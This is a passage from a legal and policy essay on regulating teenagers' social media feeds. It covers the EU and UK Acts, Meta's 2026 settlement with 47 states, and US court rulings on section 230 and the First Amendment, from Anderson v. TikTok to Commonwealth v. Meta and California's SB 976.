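The Commission has used the Act against addictive design. In 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The same year the Commission began investigating whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender system broke the law. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change the recommender system. TikTok had the right to reply before any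 final decision.

Ofcom's early fines were for other problems, such as weak age checks on pornography sites and a message board's failure to answer requests for information. The British Act is also less suited to this kind of case. Companies must consider features such as autoplay when they assess risks to children, but the main safety duties concern harmful content. Those duties do not easily cover a stream of harmless clips that keeps a child awake until 3am.

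### Meta's settlement as a code by agreement

Some American states have passed laws on feeds, including California's SB 976, which restricts personalised feeds for minors. The most specific limits on Facebook and Instagram came from a lawsuit. State attorneys general had accused Meta of encouraging excessive use by children, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13. The trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, agreeing to pay $17 billion and make design changes, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day and gave Meta six months to make the changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

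The judgment turns what might have been company policy into legally binding restrictions, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) pointed out. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift (the limit covers Facebook and Instagram combined);
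- a block on use between midnight and 6am, which again only a parent can lift;
- no notifications by default from 10pm to 7am, or from 8am to 3pm during the school year;
- no displayed counts of likes or reactions, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- the option of a feed that is not personalised;
- a better way to report harmful content, with a reply to 90% of reports within six hours.

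Meta must also use stronger age checks to find users under 18 and remove those under 13. An independent auditor will have wide access to the company's information, report regularly and be able to take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Most of the terms last ten years, but Meta has initially committed to the time limit and the night-time block for five, according to CyberInsider.

These terms look much like a building code. They set numbers in advance, an outsider checks them, and the states can complain of a breach without first finding an injured teenager. But a building code covers every building, while this agreement covers only Meta, so a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. The agreement tries to address this by withholding part of Meta's payment, about $5.3 billion according to News From The States, unless TikTok and YouTube accept similar measures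 and pay about as much themselves. If they do, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10pm to 7am.

The critic Rubinowitz, quoted by Techopedia, objected that infinite scroll and the personalised feed remain, and that autoplay stays on unless a parent turns it off. "The states put a meter on the machine," he said. That is a little unfair, because the choice of a non-personalised feed does affect the ranking. Still, the time limit is like capping the number of people in a hall with bad wiring, which reduces how many are in danger at any moment but leaves the wiring unrepaired.

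### How to measure a safe feed

Most of the settlement's terms concern hours, notifications and response times, which an auditor can count. A building inspector also relies on counting. American engineers typically design an office floor to carry 50 pounds on every square foot. The same weight strains a beam in the same way whoever is standing on it, so the engineer can calculate which beams the floor needs and the inspector can check that the builder used them.

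A feed has no agreed equivalent of the load a beam must carry. Ten clips about fasting may bore one teenager and endanger another who is recovering from anorexia. People also disagree about what counts as dangerous. A video in which a former patient describes her illness may help some viewers to seek treatment and lead others to copy her behaviour, and a filter strict enough to catch everything harmful would probably remove her video too. Unlike a beam, a recommender may also change the week after it is inspected, because the company can adjust its weights.

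Regulators could measure more than they do now. An inspector could open an account as a 15-year-old, linger on dieting clips, and count how many of the next 500 recommendations praise starvation. Repeating the test every month would account for changes in the recommender's weights. But somebody would still have to decide whether the limit should be zero, five or fifty, and that decision, unlike setting a safety limit for a beam, is partly about which lawful material children should see.

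Supporters of a code can reply that builders did not start with complete knowledge either. After the Great Fire of London in 1666, Parliament required brick or stone for the outside walls of new houses in the City, a century before chemists identified oxygen. America's electrical code grew from 47 pages in its first version to 912 in the 2023 version, according to United States Cybersecurity Magazine. On this view, two hours a day is a crude first rule, like the one about brick, that later editions can improve.

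The reply is persuasive about remedies but weaker about causes. The people who rebuilt London did not understand combustion, but nobody doubted that wooden houses had burned. People still disagree about whether feeds have made large numbers of teenagers ill. This is a reason for regulators to start with inexpensive, reversible rules, such as no notifications during lessons, and to require stronger evidence before dictating how companies rank lawful clips.

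### Whether compliance should be a defence

A company that follows a safety code will want its compliance to protect it from lawsuits. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence that the company was careful, but not as conclusive. The American Law Institute's summary of product law takes the same approach to design defects, though it treats a product that breaks an applicable safety rule as defective. In Britain, a company that adopts the measures in Ofcom's codes counts as having met the corresponding duties under the Online Safety Act. The Act also requires courts to take relevant parts of a code into account in other proceedings, but this does not give the company immunity.

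The argument for a full defence is that companies need to know what the law expects. If Meta follows the settlement's two-hour limit for teenagers and a jury then decides that a careful company would have chosen one hour, Meta will have learned very little from the settlement about what the law expects. Different juries might also choose different limits, and a company cannot easily run a separate feed for each jury's limit.

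However, codes usually set minimum standards, and the companies they govern often help to write them. A company also learns about its own feed long before a regulator does. If compliance were a complete defence, engineers who discovered a new danger would have no legal reason to fix it until the next edition of the code. The Occupiers' Liability Act avoids a similar mistake with warning signs. Under section 2(4), reproduced in *Occupiers Liability* (John and Mawdesley Thomas, 2021), a warning protects the occupier only if it was enough to make the visitor reasonably safe.

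A narrower defence would keep most of the certainty. Compliance with a rule could protect a company against claims about the hazard that the rule addresses, as long as the company had told the regulator what it knew. A company that kept to a two-hour limit would then have a good defence against a claim that its app let a teenager watch for too long, but none against a claim about what the feed showed during those two hours, which the limit was never meant to address.

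### The dieting clips under a safety code

In Britain, before the 15-year-old opened the video app, the company would have had to assess whether its recommender system might lead children to harmful material. Clips that praise starvation would probably count as promoting eating disorders, which would put them in the category that the Act treats most strictly for children. Recipes and ordinary dieting advice would not. The law therefore covers the starvation clips better than the gradual movement towards them, although a company that tested for that movement could more easily prevent its system from recommending the clips to children.

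The doctor's letter about several patients with feeds full of fasting clips would matter more under these safety rules than under the distributor rule, because it would not have to identify an unlawful clip. The company has to keep its risk assessment up to date, and Ofcom could ask why it had ignored a warning about the risk it was supposed to be assessing.

An app bound by terms like Meta's would have cut the teenager off after two hours and overnight. Two hours is still enough time for 360 clips of 20 seconds each, so the recommendations could have changed in the same way, but more slowly. A non-personalised feed might have prevented that change if the teenager or a parent had chosen one.

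Neither the British nor the European Act is aimed at a vendor that only licenses ranking code to someone else's service. Wylie's proposal would reach the vendor's engineers, who would owe professional duties like those of a structural engineer. Occupiers' law offers another way to divide responsibility. LawTeacher's *Occupiers' Liability Lecture* quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who held that premises can have several occupiers, each owing care according to "his degree of control". An occupier may also escape liability for a contractor's faulty building work if it chose the contractor sensibly and took reasonable steps to check the work. By analogy, an app company that had tested the vendor's model and left it unchanged could blame the vendor for a hidden fault, but this would be much harder for a company that retuned the weights every week.

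A fine on the app company would go to the state, not to the teenager's family. To recover the cost of treatment, the family would still need to bring a claim in negligence or product law, or under Article 54 if the company had breached its duties under European law. They might have better evidence if they could obtain the company's risk assessment and it showed that the company had known that the feed was leading users towards harm.

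## Can the design of a feed be separated from its content?

A regulator can order a company to change its feed without deciding whether the danger comes from the software or from the posts, but an injured person who sues in an American court usually has to address that question. To avoid section 230, lawyers for injured users base their complaints on design features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and late-night notifications instead of on the posts. The companies reply that the posts are what keep people on a feed, so these are still complaints about posts.

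Both sides have a point, because autoplay is the company's own code but does nothing without a clip to play. Judges have not agreed on how to decide which of these facts matters more.

### Four tests

In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), Facebook users sued Meta, saying that scam advertisements had cheated them. Judge Ryan Nelson, writing for the Ninth Circuit, told lower courts to consider each claim separately and ask where the company's legal duty came from. If the duty comes from something other than the company's role as a publisher, section 230 does not block the claim. The contract claims survived because they rested on Meta's promise to its users that it would act against harmful advertisements. Section 230 blocked the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

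This duty test works well for promises but less well for design, because a manufacturer's duty to make safe products is so broad that a lawyer can restate almost any complaint about posts as a breach of it. The plaintiff in *M.P.*, the Charleston church case, tried this and lost.

The Ninth Circuit had already offered a more practical test in *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019). The city had barred rental websites from taking bookings for homes not on its register of licensed lets. HomeAway and Airbnb argued that this would force them to police their users' listings. The court disagreed, because a site could leave every listing up and check each booking against the register. Under this monitoring test, section 230 blocks a duty that a company could meet only by reviewing what users post. A company can switch off autoplay at midnight without reviewing any clips, but it can't keep praise of starvation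 out of a feed unless a person or software recognises it.

Under *Calise*, a judge must find the source of a duty and then consider what the duty would require. These two questions can still lead to different conclusions. For example, a duty to show posts in date order requires no monitoring, but choosing an order is something publishers do.

Other judges ask whether the same feature would still have caused the injury if the posts had been harmless. If a teenager loses sleep because a phone plays clips all night, the claim is about design under this harmless-content test, because clips about football would have the same effect as clips about fasting. A claim over an eating disorder is about content, because football clips would probably not have caused it.

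Two cases about children matched with adults online show that the outcome can depend on which test a court uses. In *A.M. v. Omegle.com* (2022), a federal judge in Oregon considered what the company would have had to change. The judge let a design claim against the chat site proceed, reasoning that the site could have stopped matching minors with adults without reviewing anything its users said. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered how the child was hurt, and blocked a similar claim against a dating app because the users' communications had caused the harm.

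The Knight First Amendment Institute proposed a fourth test in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a brief to New York's highest court. The institute argued that excluding all recommendation algorithms from section 230 would devastate free speech online. It would protect a platform's use of algorithms unless that use materially contributed to the alleged illegality in a way that went beyond amplifying speech. Under this test, a platform would be protected if it moved a libel to the top of a million feeds, but not if it added a headline that made the accusation worse. The institute would also allow claims against companies over design and engineering decisions that can be separated from publishing.

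That test comes from cases about unlawful posts, such as the fake news advertisements that LeadClick helped to edit, and it is awkward to apply when every post is lawful. If clips about dieting break no law, a company that recommends them has not contributed to anyone else's unlawful conduct. Any wrong must be the company's own, and the judge still has to decide whether it can be separated from publishing.

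### The federal ruling of November 2023

The most detailed attempt to divide a platform into parts is *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was overseeing hundreds of lawsuits brought on behalf of children and teenagers against Meta, Snap, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The companies argued that the suits targeted publishing, while the plaintiffs argued that the platforms were defective products. She assessed each alleged defect separately instead of accepting either position as a whole.

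Section 230 did not block the design claims about:

- weak parental controls and age checks;
- the lack of tools for users to limit their own time;
- obstacles to deleting an account;
- obstacles to reporting predators;
- filters that alter a user's appearance, and the failure to label images made with them.

A company could fix all of these without changing which posts it published or how it displayed them.

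Section 230 did block the design claims about:

- the absence of default limits on session length, and of blocks at night or during school hours;
- a feed with no beginning or end;
- short-lived posts;
- the recommendation of children's accounts to adults;
- the timing and grouping of notifications about other users' posts;
- ranking algorithms that promote addictive use.

Gonzalez Rogers regarded ranking as a decision about whether, when and to whom to publish a post. An editor who made that decision by hand would be acting as a publisher, and in her view the same was true when software made it. She relied on *Dyroff*, in which the Ninth Circuit had protected a website's automated suggestions. The plaintiffs therefore lost their design claim over ranking, the feature that most distinguishes a personalised feed from a list.

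Section 230 did not protect a company's notifications about its own content, such as awards, because nobody else had supplied that content. But Gonzalez Rogers held that the First Amendment blocked the claim about when and how often the company sent them.

She then considered whether the remaining features were products. Again she assessed each function separately instead of classifying the whole platform, asking whether it was more like something tangible or more like ideas and expression. Parental controls, for example, resemble the locks that keep children out of physical goods. She found enough of a resemblance to let the surviving design claims proceed. Those claims no longer covered the ranking algorithm, so the ruling is weak support for calling a recommender system a product.

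The plaintiffs also kept their claims for failure to warn, including claims about features whose design section 230 protected. A company can warn parents that an endless feed may be addictive without changing the feed.

Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. Plaintiffs can challenge the lack of a timer that teenagers can choose to switch on, but not the lack of one that is on by default. Both timers limit how long a user sees posts, and neither requires the company to read any. Gonzalez Rogers saw a default limit as the company restricting its own publishing, and an optional timer as the user's decision. That follows from treating all control over the display of posts as publishing, but it shields companies from liability for omitting the timer that would probably help more teenagers.

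In October 2024 Gonzalez Rogers applied much the same approach to lawsuits by the states (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Meta appealed. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit allowed about 2,400 addiction suits to continue without ruling on section 230 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The court held that it lacked jurisdiction at that stage because section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. No appeals court had therefore yet ruled on her list.

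### Patterson v. Meta

Lawsuits over the Buffalo shooting were a much harder test of the division between design and content. On 14 May 2022 Payton Gendron, a white teenager, drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood and shot 13 people, killing ten. He believed in the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that non-white people are deliberately replacing white populations. Survivors and victims' relatives sued the companies whose services he had used, alleging that the platforms had addicted him, isolated him and fed him racist and violent material.

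The plaintiffs conceded that the racist material was constitutionally protected speech, and that section 230 prevented them from holding the companies liable merely because the material had motivated him. Their case therefore depended on the claim that they were suing the companies as product designers.

In March 2024 Justice Paula Feroleto, the trial judge in Erie County, accepted that description and refused to dismiss the suits before the plaintiffs could gather evidence. She acknowledged, however, that the companies' section 230 arguments "may ultimately prove true".

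In July 2025, the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reversed her by three votes to two in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*. Presiding Justice Stephen Lindley wrote that the plaintiffs could not plausibly allege that Gendron would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos". Lindley read the alleged defect as a failure to filter, rank or label posts in a way that would have stopped Gendron from becoming radicalised. He therefore treated the claim as a complaint about content, which section 230 blocked whatever the plaintiffs called it.

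Lindley also reasoned that the plaintiffs would lose on causation if they relied on addiction alone, because features that were addictive regardless of content could not reasonably have caused a mass murder, and Gendron's crimes had broken the causal chain.

These two holdings left the plaintiffs with no good option. Emphasizing the racist posts made their case more about publishing, but playing the posts down weakened the link between the software and the shooting. It is difficult to see how better drafting could have helped in a case like this, where the injury stems from what somebody read.

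Justice Henry Nowak, dissenting, sorted the features much as Gonzalez Rogers had, but reached a different result on some of them. Nowak saw no connection between other people's posts and the complaints about age checks, parental controls, night-time notifications and barriers to deleting an account. An endless feed and autoplay did "at least tangentially" involve posts, so Nowak considered section 230 and concluded that software which pushes different material to each person helps to create or develop that material. Lindley rejected this argument, which depends on whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech.

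Nowak began by quoting what Gendron wrote at two in the morning: "I'm a literal addict to my phone". This is good evidence of compulsive use. But Nowak later objected that some users receive videos of puppies while others receive "white nationalist vitriol". That objection fits Lindley's argument better than Nowak's, because it assumes the danger depended on which videos Gendron received.

Goldman, in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*, would go further than Lindley. When he reads a social media addiction case, he asks what the plaintiffs are addicted to, and he always answers that it is other people's content. He concludes that section 230 should routinely defeat these claims. He is right that people want to see the posts, but that doesn't mean every injury comes from what the posts say. For example, a person can lose a night's sleep watching clips that are each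 harmless.

### The decision of 23 November 2026

New York's Court of Appeals narrowly upheld the dismissal but avoided most of Lindley's reasoning. The unsigned majority opinion runs to six paragraphs. Goldman explains that the majority treated the companies in two groups. For Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, the majority left the dismissal under section 230 in place because the plaintiffs had never specified which features of those services were addictive. The dissenters agreed about Twitch, Discord and 4chan.

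The majority relied on proximate cause for Meta, Google and Reddit, holding that Gendron's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain as a matter of law". The court therefore did not need to decide whether section 230 protected those companies' designs.

Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the fourth vote, explained in her concurrence why this case failed even though a teenager's own claim might succeed. She had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design with harm to young users' mental health. In the Buffalo case, however, the design had allegedly harmed Gendron, who then researched and planned an attack on other people. Halligan knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content proximately caused someone to commit a violent crime. She also worried about how far liability would spread if plaintiffs only had to show a correlation between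 using a platform and some kind of harmful act.

Halligan's last reason was that the plaintiffs themselves accepted that racist content was a necessary link between the platforms and the shooting. Lindley had used much the same point to show that the companies were being sued as publishers, but Halligan used it to show how indirect the causal connection was. Her reasoning leaves more room for a later plaintiff whose injury does not depend on what anyone posted.

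She left the section 230 question open too. Her court had adopted a test protecting a website's "traditional editorial functions" in a 2011 defamation case about a blog. She thought that precedent did little to settle whether the test covers what a modern platform does.

Judge Jenny Rivera wrote for the three dissenters, who would have let the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit go forward. According to Peltz, they pointed to Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an "addict" whose "mental health has seriously degraded". They thought the plaintiffs had alleged enough for a jury to decide whether the design had contributed to the attack. Goldman speculates that Rivera's long opinion began as the majority opinion and that Halligan changed sides.

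Halligan and the dissenters agree about addictive design, but they wrote separate opinions, so their agreement doesn't bind lower courts. Lawyers for injured teenagers in New York will still quote it.

### Commonwealth v. Meta

Seven months earlier, the highest court in Massachusetts had answered the question that New York left open. The state had sued Meta over Instagram, which more than 300,000 teenagers there use every day. It alleged that Meta had deliberately exploited young people's vulnerability to compulsive use, through four kinds of feature:

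- about forty types of notification, enabled by default;
- infinite scroll and autoplay;
- posts that disappear, which play on the fear of missing out;
- unpredictable rewards, including a deliberate delay between the swipe that refreshes a feed and the appearance of new posts.

The state did not include personalised ranking in this list.

Justice Dalila Wendlandt of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts allowed the claims to proceed in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Meta relied on the dictionary meaning of "publisher", as the Second Circuit had in *Force*, and argued that section 230 covers any claim about how, when and to whom a company publishes. Wendlandt thought this had "a commonsense appeal" but preferred the word's meaning in defamation law, where a publisher is liable for the content of statements it passes on.

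From this she derived a two-part test. A claim treats a company as a publisher only if it would make the company liable for communicating information to others and that liability rests on the content of the information. The state's claim met the first condition but not the second. It alleged that the features themselves kept teenagers on Instagram, whatever the posts said, so the claim was "indifferent as to the content published".

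Meta objected that its features could not addict anyone without posts. Wendlandt replied that needing some content to function is different from causing harm through that content. In every case Meta cited except Gonzalez Rogers's two orders, she found that the harm came from what somebody had posted: Hamas's messages in *Force*, the exchange with a heroin dealer in *Dyroff*, and racist material in *M.P.* She was not persuaded by the two orders, which she thought had overlooked the history of publisher liability.

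This is a fair reading of what those earlier courts decided, but a less fair reading of what they wrote. Several described the protection as covering a publisher's editorial functions in general, with no condition about content. They did not need to consider such a condition because each case involved harmful content.

The state won because its claim did not depend on Instagram's content, and it would have won on that ground even if Instagram were plainly a service. Wendlandt added that Meta appeared to have written the notifications itself, which was another reason to deny it protection for them. She did not call Instagram a product. The state had compared its case with *Lemmon*, but she pointed out that Snapchat's speed filter was dangerous even if nobody posted the result, whereas autoplay and infinite scroll are tools for publishing.

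Goldman argues in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits the statute in Massachusetts and perhaps eliminates it. That overstates the effect, since a claim over a libel or a terrorist's video would still fail there. A better criticism is that the result depends on how the lawyers write the complaint. At this stage, Wendlandt had to accept the allegation that the features cause harm regardless of content. A careful lawyer can leave the posts out of the complaint and bring them in at trial, and the judge would then have to watch whether the evidence was really about the posts.

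The ruling also differs from the Ninth Circuit's on procedure, this time in the companies' favour. Wendlandt read section 230 as giving immunity from suit as well as from liability, so a company in Massachusetts can appeal at once if a judge refuses to dismiss the case. A company in the federal courts of the western states may have to go through a trial first.

### Four features under four tests

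The table applies each test to the same claim, that a feature caused a teenager's compulsive use and lost sleep. "Allowed" means only that section 230 would not block the claim. Courts have ruled on some of these combinations, and the other entries follow from the reasoning behind each test.

| Feature | Duty separate from publishing? (*Calise*) | Possible without monitoring posts? (*HomeAway*) | Same injury with harmless posts? | Knight Institute's test |
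|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Endless scroll | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Notifications | Allowed for the company's own messages; disputed for alerts about users' posts | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Personalised ranking | Probably blocked | Allowed if the change ignores subject matter | Allowed | Probably blocked |

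A judge will allow a claim over autoplay or endless scroll if they see the company's duty as building a safe product, but will block it if they see the duty as publishing fewer posts or publishing them more slowly. The monitoring test avoids this dispute over how to describe the duty, because an engineer can add a stopping point to a feed without knowing what is in it.

The tests disagree more about ranking. Choosing which post comes first is close to the centre of what publishers do, which counts against the claim under *Calise*. The Knight Institute would probably treat a higher position in the feed as amplification. Yet a company can change its ranking without reading or judging any post. For example, an engineer could set the ranking for users under 18 to give no weight to whether they watch clips to the end.

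Wendlandt's reasoning would probably allow a claim for that change if the injury was lost sleep. She wrote that a company's use of algorithms in publishing is not enough by itself for section 230 to bar a claim. But no plaintiff had asked her to apply that principle to ranking, and Gonzalez Rogers rejected a claim of this kind.

The entries also depend on the injury. If the teenager's complaint is an eating disorder caused by clips about fasting, every "allowed" in the harmless-content column probably becomes "blocked", including the one for autoplay. The monitoring column changes less, because switching off autoplay still requires no review of posts, although stopping the ranking system from recommending clips about fasting now does.

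The harmless-content test therefore sorts injuries better than features. This is a reason to prefer it, because Section 230 concerns liability for information that someone else provided, and the test shows whether that information caused the injury. The monitoring test is a useful check on the remedy, because Congress worried that services would have to review more messages than anyone could read. Together, the tests would allow a claim that a feed held a teenager's attention for too long, but block a claim that it showed the teenager harmful content. Sorting by feature alone gives less sensible results, such as protecting an endless feed even when the plaintiff objects only to the lack of a stopping point.

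### Two versions of the dieting case

The family of the 15-year-old in the running case could try either kind of claim. If they sued over lost sleep and compulsive use, and blamed autoplay and midnight notifications, they would have a good chance of getting past section 230 in Massachusetts and a poorer one before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. But the damages would be for exhaustion and missed school, and might not cover the hospital bill for the eating disorder.

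If the family sues over the teenager's eating disorder, they will need to explain how the feed caused it, and the natural explanation is that it moved from recipes to clips praising starvation. Lindley would ask whether the teenager would have fallen ill after watching cat videos. The family's best answer is to say as little as possible about the clips and challenge the feed's weights. They can argue that the company chose to reward lingering, knew or should have known that this pushes some users towards ever more extreme material of any kind, and could have reduced the effect without looking at any posts.

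That argument satisfies the monitoring test but only partly satisfies the harmless-content test. A feed that drifts from jogging to marathons has the same design, and most people would not call it dangerous. To show why the drift hurt this teenager, the family's lawyers would have to tell the jury what content it led to.

A failure-to-warn claim avoids some of this difficulty because the company could warn parents without changing the order of the clips. Under the 2023 federal ruling, the family could argue that the company should have told parents that its ranking tends to intensify whatever a child lingers on.

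## Is a recommendation the platform's own speech?

A failure-to-warn claim does not challenge the order in which TikTok shows clips. If a family sues over the order itself, the court must decide whether a recommendation is the company's own speech, and either answer both helps and hurts the company. If TikTok speaks for itself when its software recommends a video to a child, section 230 may not apply, because the statute only covers information from someone else, but TikTok gains a First Amendment defence. If a recommendation is not speech, that defence weakens, and so does the comparison with a newspaper editor, on which much of the section 230 defence rests.

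### Four combinations

Section 230 protection depends on who provided the information that the lawsuit is about, while First Amendment protection depends on whether the company was expressing something. Because these tests are different, a company can win on both or lose on both. The editor of a poetry anthology expresses something by choosing the poems, but a libel in one of them still came from the poet.

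| | First Amendment protects the recommendation | First Amendment does not protect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Section 230 covers it** | Judges dismiss most suits early. If Congress repealed section 230, the company would still have a constitutional defence. | Suits for damages still fail, but Congress could end the immunity by changing the statute. States can regulate feeds if their laws don't conflict with section 230. |
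| **Section 230 does not cover it** | The suit continues, but the claimant needs a kind of claim that the Constitution allows against speech, such as defamation. | Ordinary tort law applies. The claimant has to prove negligence or a defect, and causation. |

Companies argue that both protections apply, and injured users argue that neither does. Some recent rulings have granted one protection but not the other, mostly because judges disagree about one Supreme Court decision.

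### Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove, demote or label users' posts. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also explained how the First Amendment applies to a platform's main feed.

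Kagan relied on earlier cases in which a state had tried to force people to carry someone else's message. Florida could not make the *Miami Herald* print a candidate's reply to its criticism, and Massachusetts could not make parade organisers include a group whose message they did not want to convey. Kagan reasoned that Texas was doing much the same by making platforms display and promote posts they objected to. Calvert (2026) explains in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* that she treated Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage as "expressive products" because the companies make editorial judgements about what to show and how to show it. The majority did not discuss section 230.

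Kagan was referring mostly to judgements in the companies' written rules, which disfavour certain kinds of post whoever the user is. She accepted that ranking usually depends on a user's interests and past activity. In a footnote quoted in Calvert (2026), *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, she said she was not considering feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and ignore any independent standards for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same issue in a concurrence, asking what would follow if a platform simply showed each person "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like", but she did not answer.

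Hardly any large platform runs a feed that fits the footnote exactly. X's ranking software, for example, applies a content standard when it removes spam and gore at the end, but the scores it assigns midway come almost entirely from predictions about the user. A judge will therefore tend to find expression in the feed as a whole, but may find none when looking only at the personalised ranking.

### Anderson v. TikTok

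Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You" page recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which urged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. She copied it and died. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, for negligence and strict product liability. She alleged that TikTok knew about the challenge, let users post videos of it, and promoted them to children. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the suit under section 230.

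The Third Circuit revived *Anderson v. TikTok* in August 2024, eight weeks after *Moody*. Judge Patty Shwartz (2024) reasoned that section 230 protects a service from claims over information "provided by another", but not from claims over its own speech. *Moody* had held that a platform engages in its own expression when it uses an algorithm to compile other people's posts. Shwartz concluded that the same activity must be the platform's own speech under section 230. Anderson was suing over TikTok's recommendation, so the statute did not block her claims.

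TikTok had made this easier by conceding that the algorithm described in the complaint was just like those in *Moody* and did not respond solely to users' behaviour. Shwartz therefore did not have to decide how to treat a feed that fits Kagan's footnote. She also suggested that TikTok might have looked more like a repository if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. She acknowledged that the ruling might depart from *Force*, *Dyroff* and other cases, but pointed out that they predated *Moody*.

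Judge Paul Matey reached much of the same result without treating the recommendation as speech. He thought that distinguishing "first-party" from "third-party" speech confused the statute with the Constitution. Like Justice Thomas, he thought that section 230 left distributor liability in place. It therefore protected TikTok for hosting the videos, but not for continuing to distribute them once it knew they were dangerous, or for recommending them to particular children. Matey compared TikTok to a telegraph company, which was not usually responsible for the messages it carried but could be liable if it knew that one was harmful. Anderson had alleged that TikTok knew its algorithm was recommending the challenge to children and that several had already died.

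Matey also answered the trade associations' argument from section 230(f)(4), which mentions software that organises content. He read that provision as a definition that grants no immunity itself and shows only that a service does not become the source of a post by organising it.

### The criticism of Anderson

Calvert rejects the majority's logic for much the same reason as the trade associations in *Patterson*. A company can have a constitutional right to arrange other people's posts without becoming the author of each one. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit's Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* argues that deciding to host a post at all is also protected expression, so on Shwartz's reasoning hosting would be the platform's own speech too, and section 230 would protect almost nothing.

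The history of the statute supports this criticism. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that common law already made publishers liable for other people's libels that they chose to print. Congress passed section 230 to spare online services that liability. If editorial control turned other people's posts into the platform's own speech, a service like Prodigy would be liable again, which is the result Congress meant to overturn.

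Shwartz would presumably answer that her ruling covers only unrequested recommendations. That limit is sensible, but it does not come from *Moody*, which protected removing posts as well as promoting them. Goldman, in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, also objected to the outcome, writing that "justice is not served when the wrong entities are held liable".

Some people who wanted Anderson to win also disliked the court's reasoning. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) accepts that section 230 should not block claims about TikTok's own algorithmic design. McBrien is a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for limits on how companies use personal data. If a recommendation is speech for every purpose, companies can use the First Amendment to challenge the regulations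 that EPIC supports.

The best point in the majority's favour is the charge of unfairness, which the publishing model also faces. Shwartz quoted Justice Thomas's complaint that platforms accept full responsibility for their websites when this brings constitutional protection, but disclaim it when it could bring liability. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* describes the case as an example of how *Moody*'s free-speech logic can "boomerang" on the platforms. But Congress chose to separate publishing from a publisher's liability, so platforms can have both constitutional protection and immunity from liability without contradiction.

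Shwartz's approach also overlooks what hurt Nylah. Anderson's lawyers described the feed as telling users that its videos would interest them. That message is harmless by itself. The danger came from the video, which another user had made, and from sending it to a ten-year-old. Matey addresses this more directly, because he asks what TikTok knew about the video when it was sent. His approach would help the family in the running case less, since perhaps nobody knew that any particular dieting clip was dangerous.

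The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 23 October 2024, so the ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 in *M.P.*, the Charleston church case.

A later Delaware case suggests that losing section 230 immunity does not automatically make a platform liable. Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, sued Meta over advertisements falsely claiming that he endorsed CBD products, which are made from cannabis. Goldman's *Courts Are Echoing The Third Circuit's Repeal of Section 230* reports that the judge followed *Anderson* and denied Meta immunity, but dismissed the suit because Huckabee had not properly pleaded his claims. The law-firm alert *Third Circuit Revives Claims Related to Social Media Impersonation Ads* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Third Circuit revived his claims under an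 Arkansas law on the use of a person's name or image. Under both rulings, Huckabee still had to show that Meta had committed a wrong.

### California's law on personalised feeds

Courts can also face the constitutional question without section 230. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) regulates feeds in advance, and the companies challenged it on free-speech grounds.

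The Act calls a feed "addictive" if it recommends or prioritises users' posts on the basis of information about the user or the user's device. No one has to show that the feed has addicted anybody. The definition leaves out private messages, most search results, and posts from creators whom the user has expressly asked to see. For other personalised feeds:

- a company may not provide one to a user it knows is a minor without verifiable parental consent;
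- parents must have a control that limits their child's time on the feed, set to one hour a day unless they change it;
- parents must also be able to make a non-personalised feed the default;
- from 1 January 2027, companies must assess whether users are minors, under rules set by the state's Attorney General.

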